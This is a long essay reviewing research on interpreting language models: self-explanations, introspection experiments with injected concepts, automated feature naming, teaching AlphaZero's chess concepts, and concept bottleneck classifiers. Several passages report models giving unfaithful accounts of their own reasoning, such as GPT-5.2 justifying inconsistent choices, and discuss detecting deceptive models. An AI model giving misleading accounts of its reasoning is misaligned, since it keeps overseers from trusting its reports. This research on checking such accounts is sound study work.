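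Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. The model let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve, again killing the men.

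Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The original model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers see this as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

The advantage is consistent but small. The GPT-5 models' own explanations, for example, scored 35.9%, while explanations from outside models scored 31.7%. In all five model families, a model with no access to the one it was explaining provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. One possible cause of the remaining tenth is that a model may favour certain kinds of reason, which could shape both its explanation and its next answer even if it has no access to how it reached the first. The predictors were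 also language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations would help people.

### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

The most direct test of a model's explanation is to compare it with what researchers find inside the model. In Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, a model's description of how it had added two numbers differed from the computation researchers traced. Training text contains many descriptions of the method taught in schools, so the model could easily describe carrying the one however it had added the numbers.

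One mismatch doesn't show that models can never report on themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic tested whether a model could report a concept added to its hidden states. He recorded the hidden states that a word such as "dust" produced, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's hidden states while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. A correct reply had to name the concept and report the injection before mentioning the word, so that the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

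Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Lindsey stresses that the model still failed in most trials. He could verify only that it had detected and named the concept. When it added that a thought felt "overly intense", it may have been making that up.

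Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state that it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The dependence must be internal, and not come from the model reading its own earlier output.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in this state, and not just turn the state into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" might say "I am thinking about love" without registering anything about itself.

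Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the last condition, which is the main point of dispute. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model might just detect that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the hidden states unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. Even when the models could also choose "the text was manipulated", they failed to distinguish these trials from real injections. The team couldn't test the Claude models, because outsiders have no access to their hidden states.

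In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked three models to name the position or say that there was none. The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although the team had selected concepts that the models located well.

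They also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, which mix information between tokens by computing weighted averages. One group of heads affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the team redirected these later heads to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents those states as its own.

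The task may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B. The model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later. A simple probe reached 99.1% in the first-layer setting. It also reached 37% in a version of the model with random weights, where guessing would give 11%. The change leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that reports it may have no wider access to its own computation.

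Training affects what a model says about itself too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), OLMo-3.1-32B began detecting injections with almost no false alarms only after it was trained on pairs of better and worse responses. When the researchers disabled the model's learned tendency to refuse, it detected more injections but also gave more false alarms. A model's denial that it noticed anything may therefore reflect its training more than its internal state.

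Evidence from more ordinary tasks is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, after special training, predicted its own behaviour in ways that suggested access to internal information. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that models lack access to their internal processes is too strong, because some models can report some changes to their hidden states. But a researcher introduced those changes, and detecting an injected thought about dust falls far short of identifying why the model predicted heart disease.

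### Evidence to check, or a teacher to learn from?

One position is that a self-explanation is evidence about a model and becomes an interpretation only after someone has checked it. It can save investigators a lot of time by suggesting where to look. For example, a doctor who reads "I based this on the patient's age" can test the explanation by changing the age and asking again. Until then she has only a hypothesis, though it may well persuade her. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong. They recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, and they say that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful one.

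People who hold this view have to show that the checks work. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves doubt many of them. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a changed answer may be unrelated to the reason being tested. Models also continue to judge a text's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. The stated reason may have been false, or the altered text may have prompted the model to guess. People who hold this view also have to apply the same standard to other methods, including the names researchers give to sparse autoencoder features.

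In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue instead for *agentic interpretability*. Been Kim, the first author, also co-wrote the 2017 definition. In this approach, a model actively helps a person understand it over a long conversation, while keeping track of what the person knows and finds confusing. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals and produce something fixed, such as a chart or a circuit.

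Their best argument is that understanding happens in a person, and different people need different explanations. A circuit diagram is the same for everyone, whereas a good teacher notices that a student has misunderstood and tries another example. Such teaching could matter most for concepts that no human has yet. They imagine a chess program that teaches a grandmaster an unfamiliar strategy through questions and puzzles chosen to be just beyond the player's current ability.

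Kim and colleagues write that "models do not know why they behave as they do", but suggest that a person and a model can find out together, for example when the person asks what the model would do in a series of hypothetical cases. They accept that this approach needs a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so inspecting the model's internals may be better for detecting deception. They propose combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internals, so that a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see.

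Their examples are hypothetical, and they would still have to show that the conversation gives people understanding they couldn't get otherwise. They suggest testing whether a person can afterwards predict the model's behaviour in new cases, or whether the chess player's rating improves. A convincing experiment would also need comparison groups. One could spend the same time studying the model's answers or the output of an inspective method. Another could talk to a different model about the first one, as in Mayne and colleagues' swap. If this second group did equally well, the benefit would come from a good tutor rather than from the model explaining itself.

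Both positions require a test, but they can give different results because one tests whether the model's account is true and the other tests whether the person can use it to predict the model's behaviour. A model might tell a user that it refuses dangerous requests when it actually reacts to certain words. The user would predict most refusals correctly but be wrong about their cause. The mistake would become apparent only with a harmless question that contains one of those words, such as how to kill a frozen program.

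### Does the definition need the word "faithful"?

A false self-explanation already fails the definition under the counterfactual account of explanation, so the word "faithful" is redundant. But people also use "explain" for giving a reason, true or not, as when a late employee explains that his train was delayed, though it was on time. Adding "faithful" to the definition would prevent readers who understand "explain" this way from accepting any fluent justification as an interpretation.

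Requiring faithfulness would also make the definition harder to apply. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Researchers use substitute measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, as Young's two scoring methods did on identical data. Faithfulness also varies from one explanation to the next. The same model, asked in the same way, may give a helpful account of one patient and a highly misleading account of another, whereas Lee and colleagues needed a definition for choosing methods. A strict reading of "faithful" would exclude self-explanation and probably many methods that examine the model's internals.

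An easier change would be to require that someone has tested the explanation against the model's behaviour or internals. A reader can usually find out whether a paper reports such a test, even when experts disagree about how faithful the explanation is. Untested self-explanations and untested names for features would then not count as interpretations. However, even a weak test would be enough, so readers would still have to ask what the test could have detected.

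## Human-understandable terms: whose terms, and for what use

A well-tested explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote of presenting something in understandable terms "to a human", which at least implies a reader. Lee and colleagues' phrase "human-understandable terms" omits the reader, which suggests that terms are understandable or not regardless of who reads them.

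Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what research on circuits tends to produce. A patient who read this about a diagnostic model probably wouldn't know what a layer is. A doctor might, but she would want to know whether the diagnosis depended on something clinically relevant. An interpretability researcher would understand the sentence but learn little from it, because it leaves out what passes between the layers and which outputs this affects. Orgad and colleagues think even a developer fixing the model needs something more specific.

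Suppose further work showed that layer 7 picks up the name of the hospital from a patient's record and layer 9 uses it to predict heart disease. The researcher needs all of this detail because she wants to test the account by intervening on the two layers. The doctor needs to know only that the prediction depended partly on which hospital the patient attended. A regulator would want to know how often this happens across thousands of patients, which neither of the other accounts covers. All three accounts could be true, and each is in terms that some human understands.

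### Expertise and time

Doshi-Velez and Kim expected explanations to depend on the reader's expertise, partly because experts group information into different "cognitive chunks" than laypeople do. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders, so an explanation that uses this category gives her one thing to remember, while a layperson has two. Experts may also prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one, so a shorter explanation isn't always better.

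It's also hard to measure the length of an explanation by counting its chunks. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that one typical example can contain much more information than one feature. An explanation can also define a new chunk in terms of old ones and then use it, as a textbook does, so the reader has less to process at once.

The time available to read an explanation also matters. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has very little, while a scientist studying a large biological dataset may have hours or days.

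An explanation can be written in human-understandable terms and still be too long for a person to use. Suppose 1.5 million features inside a model each have a clear, correct 20-word description. Reading all 30 million words at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take 250 days, or about a working year. A reader who finished would have forgotten most of the descriptions and probably couldn't say why the model refused a particular question.

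Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but this complete map wasn't enough to understand the worm.

The definition would be better if it required terms that the intended reader can understand in the time available. Researchers would then have to name a reader, as Orgad and colleagues also ask. The year-long document could still qualify as a reference work if it had an index that led a developer to the twenty descriptions she needed.

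### How a language model names a feature

Nobody could write 1.5 million descriptions by hand, so researchers have language models write them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey these methods. Many of them extend one that OpenAI researchers applied in 2023 to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages in which a neuron is most active.
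2. Show these passages to a second language model, which writes a short description, such as "references to the 1980s".
3. Give the description and some text to a language model that acts as a simulator. It has to guess how active the neuron is at each token.
4. Compare the guesses with the neuron's true activity.

The score is a correlation. If $a_t$ is the true activity at token $t$, $g_t$ is the simulator's guess, and a bar marks an average, then

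$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(g_t - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (g_t - \bar g)^2}}$$

In an invented example, a neuron has activity 0, 9, 6, 0 and 0 on the five words of "Her 1985 Walkman still works". A simulator given the description "references to the 1980s" might predict 0, 10, 2, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.90 with the neuron's activity. Given the description "years", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.79. "Years" is a much worse description, because it predicts activity at "1620" and none at "Walkman", but its score on this sentence is only slightly lower. Some evaluators therefore add passages that don't match the description and check that the neuron is inactive where it should be.

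The scores for GPT-2 XL were mostly very low, and only 1,000 of its 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. One reason is that a single description can't cover a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now describe sparse autoencoder features instead. The descriptions are also often too broad, and changing the prompt or the describing model can change the description of the same neuron. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether language models tend to produce simple descriptions, such as names of cities, and miss abstract ones, such as agreement between subject and verb, but they leave the question for future research.

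High scores are hard to interpret as well. The simulator is a model that nobody fully understands, so a good score may reflect its ability to spot patterns more than the quality of the description. For example, it might link "Walkman" with "1985" regardless of the description.

The procedure also describes only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the output. To find out, a researcher can activate the neuron artificially and see whether the model's text changes as the description predicts. Feldhus and Kopf consider such tests the most rigorous, but most automated scores are still correlations.

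This scoring is a form of forward simulation in which a language model replaces the human volunteer, so it is evaluation by proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim normally want experiments with people first, but they allow a proxy while a method is immature. That was a fair reason to use one in 2023, but it becomes less convincing once developers rely on the descriptions.

A language model that scores descriptions in place of people knows words that most readers don't. A description such as "nouns in the genitive of negation", a construction in Russian grammar, might score very well and mean nothing to a doctor. Singh and colleagues also warn that a language model may rate its own output too favourably. Feldhus and Kopf report that researchers who study model internals use human evaluation less than those in related fields. They suggest this is because it's difficult and expensive to label a component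 that responds to many things, and because the field has traditionally written explanations for experts who debug models.

### People judge the names

Madsen and colleagues did test concept names on people. The names came from a library of 33,732 concepts they had built for training an interpretable language model. A Mistral language model had tagged millions of passages, a clustering algorithm had grouped the tags, and the Mistral model had named the groups.

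That model also judged the results, scoring from 1 to 5 how clearly the assigned concepts were present in a passage. The average was 3.50, and 98% of the scores were 2 or higher. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success, although the judge's instructions describe it as "tangentially related". On a small matched sample, people gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model did, so the model's scores for its own work don't seem to have been inflated.

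Madsen and colleagues didn't think this was enough. A language model can write a fluent name for a group of unrelated passages, and a person may approve the name without asking whether she would have thought of it herself. They call a concept human-meaningful if people with suitable expertise can understand it and "would want to use" it when assessing a model.

For the human study, they represented each concept by a list of words that were unusually common in its passages. They ranked each word $w$ for a concept $c$ by its lift:

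$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "orbit" made up 0.5% of the words in a concept's passages but only 0.01% of the words overall, its lift would be 50.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists, which covered 100 concepts from a range of subjects. They named each list they were given and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% rated the list 4 or 5 and 17% rated it 1 or 2. Agreement between raters was moderate. Differences between concepts accounted for about 43% of the variation in the ratings, and for 53% of the concepts the raters were unanimous about whether the list was coherent.

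In the second phase, eight people rated how well several candidate names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Origin of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The language model | 3.98 |
| A person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A different concept from the same area of the library | 2.08 |

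In paired comparisons, the name a language model gave a list of words beat a person's with a probability of 0.62. The model's average lead was 0.22 points for the least coherent lists and over 0.5 for the others. If the model had just been good at inventing plausible names for anything, its lead would probably not have depended on how coherent the list was.

The study has several limits, some of which Madsen and colleagues state. It tested their method of naming concepts rather than each of the 33,732 names, and the second phase covered only about 0.1% of the library. The raters may have lacked the expertise that some concepts needed. They also judged names against lists of words rather than the passages.

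The comparison between the model and the people wasn't quite equal either, because the model had 50 to 100 tags for each group it named, while the people had only the list of words. The low ratings for names from other concepts are therefore better evidence than the model's better result, because they show that people could tell a right name from a nearly right one.

People in the study recognised the concepts, but nobody tried to use them to assess a model, which is the other half of what Madsen and colleagues mean by "human-meaningful". Singh and colleagues regard people's judgements of explanations as weak evidence because a highly rated explanation may not improve anything in practice. After the human experiment, Madsen and colleagues use a language model to judge, on a large scale, whether the words linked to a concept match its name. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this order. The human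 experiment shows that the task makes sense to people, but no language model acted as a judge in it, so it doesn't show that a model would score the task as they do.

### Concepts without a word

All these methods assume that the right name exists. A language model that has to describe a feature in English will produce an English phrase, even if people have no word for what the feature represents.

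Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their best-known example is move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and AlphaGo won the game, but people have yet to work out the general idea behind the move.

The mismatch may also affect concepts that seem familiar. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this name encourages people to assume the network's concept matches their own. They would prefer a new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the two concepts probably differ in ways nobody has found yet.

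They want such words to be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, whereas "thing" applies to too much to be informative. The person learning the concept also has to be able to understand it.

Researchers can add a word to a language model's vocabulary by training only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, they trained a word meant to capture the standard for a good response used by Google's model Gemma. They had Gemma generate several responses to each instruction and score them, then trained the word so that a request for a response with that quality would favour the highest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive recipe.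 When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, Gemma declined to give a recipe because it might be unsafe. Gemma gave the two kinds of response average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

A person could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but they could have learned the same thing by reading its scores. The gap in scores is small, and Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether the word helped anyone understand Gemma. Gemma could use the new word as soon as training ended, but a person still has to work out its meaning from examples.

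Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that a long enough description in ordinary words would do instead of a new word. They reply that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but they make a stronger claim in their title, that we can't understand AI without new words. If a paragraph of ordinary English can convey a concept, the concept is already human-understandable, even if it takes longer to explain. The harder case is a concept that nobody can put into words and people can learn only from examples.

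### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts of this sort. They searched the hidden states of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, for patterns associated with its plans. They kept the patterns that contained something missing from human games and that helped another AI system choose the same moves as AlphaZero. They then collected chess positions to illustrate each remaining concept.

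Four of the world's strongest grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions. They then saw what AlphaZero would play in those positions, along with some of its calculations. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Schut and colleagues gave the players no names or verbal definitions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it after |
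|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 12 to 16 positions per step, so the gains were five, three, two and one positions. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of positions may have been easier for some players. Learning also failed in some cases, as when one player found AlphaZero's move for a concept at the start but missed it in a later position. But the scores may understate what was learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

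In one example position, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work when it would otherwise have lost the game. The grandmaster, who had seen only AlphaZero's moves, called the idea "clever" and correctly explained much of its point.

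Whether this teaching satisfies the definition depends first on whether "understandable" terms are ones people already understand or ones they can come to understand. The second reading seems better, because every technical term was once new to its readers, and the first reading would rule out any explanation that taught them something new. By the second reading, AlphaZero's concepts are human-understandable, though perhaps only to a few people. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they thought such players had the best chance of understanding the concepts.

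The definition also requires an explanation of the model's behaviour, and the case for that is weaker. What the grandmaster learned about the bishop explains why the move is good, but it may not be why AlphaZero chose it. Another program could play the same move for a different reason, and the lesson would be just as valuable to the player. That lesson would still count as interpretation under Singh and colleagues' wider definition, but not under Lee and colleagues'. A grandmaster who can predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions has learned to recognise that behaviour, but showing that the concept causes the behaviour requires an intervention. Schut and colleagues did this for familiar chess themes, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when they strengthened that theme's pattern in its hidden states.

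### Does an interpretation have to be useful?

A new chess concept has a clear use because players want to win. Singh and colleagues' definition of interpretation requires "relevant" knowledge, meaning knowledge that is useful for a particular problem and audience. A relevant interpretation might help a programmer fit generated code into her own, or help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

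Orgad and colleagues make usefulness a standard for judging research instead of part of the definition. They call work actionable if it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, and they judge it by how precisely researchers describe the proposed action and how well the action has been tested. A finding meant to help developers control a model should also work better than simpler methods, such as rewriting the prompt. A lot of research falls short of this standard. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

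Usefulness works better as a standard for judging interpretations than as part of the definition, because a finding can become useful long after someone makes it. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2021 paper which argued that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that stores facts. The paper recommended no particular action but later inspired methods for editing a model's factual knowledge. If the definition required usefulness, the paper would have become an interpretation only when somebody found a use for it, even though its content had not changed.

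A method can also be useful without explaining the model. For example, a developer could use Wikipedia page views to flag doubtful answers without learning anything about how the model works. Orgad and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their standard only to work that sets out to explain or analyse a model.

Another reply is that understanding can be worth having before anyone knows what to do with it. In a talk to interpretability researchers, *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) recounts how Galileo showed the Venetian Senate distant ships through his telescope. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

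Galileo's success story supports the modest claim that an explanation can be good before it has any application. Orgad and colleagues accept this claim, and say only that the field would have more impact if researchers kept track of what their findings make possible. The story can't show how often curiosity pays off, because nobody tells stories about the times it led nowhere. A reader also objected that Galileo had been working on deep questions about the heavens and was not just idly curious, and Bau agreed and revised the text.

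An explanation still needs a reader with a purpose, because the purpose determines how much detail it should contain and how long it may take to read. The purpose doesn't have to be practical. Doshi-Velez and Kim list scientific understanding first among the reasons for wanting an explanation, so a researcher who only wants to know how a model adds two numbers is as legitimate a reader as the doctor.

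## The excluded methods: models that predict through named concepts

Lee and colleagues cite three works for the methods they exclude, and all three use concept bottlenecks. The design comes from a 2020 paper on classifying images by Koh and others, including Been Kim, co-author of the 2017 definition. A concept bottleneck model first estimates which named concepts are present in an input, and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. If $x$ is the input, $g$ the part that estimates the concepts and $f$ the part that predicts the answer, then

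$$c = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(c)$$

The second part, $f$, is usually a weighted sum, so a person can see how much each concept counted.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that identifies birds. The model misses the bird's striped chest in a photograph and predicts the wrong species. A user who notices the mistake can mark "striped chest" as present, and the model then predicts the right species from the corrected list of concepts.

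The explanation can mislead if the concept scores carry more information than the concepts' names suggest, a problem known as information leakage. Suppose the bird model scores "striped chest" at 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. A person would read both scores as "striped", but $f$ could use the difference to tell the species apart. The difference might reflect the shape of the beak, which none of the concepts covers. A badly chosen concept can also leak. If a model predicts whether a review is positive from the concept "positive review", its explanation is true but useless because it only restates the prediction.

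*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent leakage from images by having one model write a caption and training a classifier on the caption alone. The classifier can't use any visual detail the caption leaves out, but a person still has to trust the model that wrote the caption.

### Text Bottleneck Models

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to propose concepts and to score texts on them. Their system starts with no concepts and runs for 30 rounds. In each round, it finds training texts that its current concepts don't distinguish, and GPT-4 proposes a concept that might separate them. For example, two restaurant reviews may both praise the food and atmosphere, but one gives five stars and the other three because the menu is limited. The concept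 "menu variety" would separate them. The system keeps a new concept only if it improves predictions enough on a sample of 100 training texts.

To score a text, GPT-4 answers a multiple-choice question about each concept and quotes the passage that supports its answer. The system converts the answers to +1, 0 or −1, and a linear model predicts the label from these scores. The linear model's weights show which concepts matter across the whole dataset, and the scores and quotations explain each prediction.

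Scores with only three possible values leave little room for hidden information, but some of the concepts themselves leaked. Three of the researchers checked the concepts for six datasets and judged that 15% directly performed the task they were meant to help with. Redundancy, another common fault, affected 25%.

Ludan and colleagues tested the system on 12 datasets, most with 250 training texts. The table shows its average accuracy on the nine classification datasets.

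| Task | Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 with up to 10 examples | GPT-3.5 with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (3 datasets) | 89.6% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Other tasks (6 datasets) | 74.5% | 76.5% | 82.3% |

The bottleneck barely reduced accuracy on sentiment but reduced it a lot on some other tasks. In detecting fake news, the system was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that some tasks don't divide into independent concepts. Whether a claim is true, for instance, may depend on when someone made it. GPT-4 was also poor at scoring texts on the fake news concepts. For the median concept, its answers matched those of crowd workers 55% of the time, compared with 89% for restaurant reviews.

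The named concepts exposed a fault that accuracy alone would not have shown. In one task, the system had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, which should require comparing the two. Some of the concepts it used concerned only one of the sentences. Researchers already knew that clues in this dataset allow such shortcuts, but someone who didn't could have learned it from the list of concepts.

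Text Bottleneck Models don't change a language model's architecture, because they use GPT-4 only to answer questions. A better reason to leave them out of a survey on explaining language models' behaviour is that they explain why the linear model predicted three stars, but not why GPT-4 gave "menu variety" a score of −1.

They are also expensive to run, since every new text requires a separate question to GPT-4 for each concept. *ClinStructor* (2025), which proposes a rival method for medical records, criticises the cost of the repeated rounds of training needed to build them and the small size of the test datasets. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) describes a general trade-off between the cost of scoring many candidate concepts and the risk of missing useful ones. Later methods try to reduce the cost. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025),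 for example, label the concepts with a small language model, without human labels or annotations from a large model.

### C3M

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) put the bottleneck inside the language model. Their method, C3M, adds a small layer to an existing model such as BERT or GPT-2. This layer turns the model's hidden state into scores for concepts such as "food" and "service", and a linear layer then predicts the label from those scores. They added a layer instead of shrinking an existing one because a hidden state has far more numbers than there are concepts, and shrinking a layer to match would damage the model's representation of the text.

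People supplied the first few concepts, such as acting and storyline for film reviews. ChatGPT suggested others, such as the soundtrack, and labelled each review as positive, negative or unknown on each concept. Some of its labels were wrong, so Tan and colleagues blended pairs of training examples by taking weighted averages of their hidden states, concept labels and final labels, with weights of, for example, 70% and 30%. This made the model less sensitive to individual labelling mistakes.

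In tests with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on restaurant and film reviews, the bottleneck changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.6 percentage points compared with ordinary training on the same texts. Without blending, each model lost more than three points on restaurant reviews. Correcting wrong concept scores by hand improved the predictions and setting scores at random made them worse, so the models relied on their concept layers.

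Tan and colleagues got the best results by training the language model, concept layer and final layer together. Joint training may make leakage easier, because it adjusts the concept scores partly to improve the final prediction, whether or not the scores still match their names. Their experiments used only fairly small models, none of which generated text.

### CB-LLM as a classifier

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, developed a method called CB-LLM, with one version that classifies text and another that generates it. They build the classifier in five steps:

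1. Sun and colleagues write four concepts that are typical of each class and ask ChatGPT to list more like them. For negative reviews on Yelp, a site where people review businesses, their own four include "overpriced" and "unappetizing food".
2. A separate, small model turns each concept and each training text into a list of numbers, and the two lists determine how well they match.
3. A correction sets a concept's score to zero if the score is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
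4. Further training adjusts the language model and a new concept layer so that the layer's units reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A final linear layer learns to predict the class from the units, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. It ignores negative activations, because it would be unclear whether a negative value for "overpriced" meant "cheap" or just "price not mentioned".

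If $E$ is the small model, $x$ the text and $c_j$ a concept, the score in the second step is

$$s_j = E(c_j) \cdot E(x)$$

For example, if the list for "overpriced" is [0.6, 0.8] and the list for a review is [0.8, 0.6], the score is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$. This calculation takes far less computation than querying a large language model about every pair of text and concept. Sun and colleagues calculate that labelling one of their datasets, with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, would take about 267 million queries.

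Once the classifier is trained, a unit's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. Sun and colleagues show a review that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

| Unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 to "negative" |
| Amazing flavours | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.75 to "positive" |

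If these are the only active units, the classifier predicts "negative", because 2.4 is more than 1.75. Switching off "overpriced" reduces its contribution to zero and changes the prediction to "positive". This is an explanation by the counterfactual standard, because it identifies a change that reverses the result, and anyone can check it by making the change.

Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit for the whole Yelp test set, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews, or 79%, clearly implied that something was overpriced. The unit therefore seems closely related to price, though switching it off also changed the predictions for 564 reviews that may not have complained about price. The 79% figure would be more informative with a comparison, such as the share of all negative reviews that complain about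 price.

The experiment was meant to remove a judgement that varies between people and places, not to improve accuracy. The classifier was originally right about 98% of the time, so most of the 2,726 reviews were probably negative, which would make the new predictions for them wrong.

### Accuracy and the names of the units

With RoBERTa as the underlying language model, the classifier was about as accurate as a version of RoBERTa trained in the ordinary way:

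| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| News articles, 4 topics | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

Sun and colleagues summarise their results as "nearly on par with black-box LLMs (within 1% gap)". This is true of the classifier in this table, but with GPT-2 as the underlying model, the gap on news articles was nearly two points.

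The correction in the third step adds 3.6 points on average, but it seems to do more than correct errors. The lobster review says the food is good, so a high score for "amazing flavours" would be right. But the correction sets that score to zero because the review is labelled "negative" and the concept comes from the positive list. The scores used to train the concept layer therefore contain information about the class, and a unit trained on them may represent "this is a positive review" as much as "the flavours are amazing".

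Some of the published explanations seem to result from this. Sun and colleagues picked three Yelp reviews at random and printed the classifier's five strongest reasons for each. One reviewer liked a restaurant's food, prices and helpful staff, and tried sushi there for the first time. The reasons for the positive prediction included "engaging podcasts", "quick and easy setup" and "clear signage for directions", and none of the five mentioned food. "Engaging podcasts" was also the top reason for a positive review of a circus show.

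These units did contribute to the predictions, so the explanations are faithful about which units the classifier used, but the units' names are wrong. A bottleneck forces the prediction to pass through certain units without ensuring that the unit named "engaging podcasts" responds to podcasts.

Sun and colleagues did ask crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a unit's name matched the five texts that activated it most. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and a comparison system 2.75. The workers rated only the five most strongly activated units for each dataset, or 20 of 1,148 in all, so the ratings provide little evidence about the rest.

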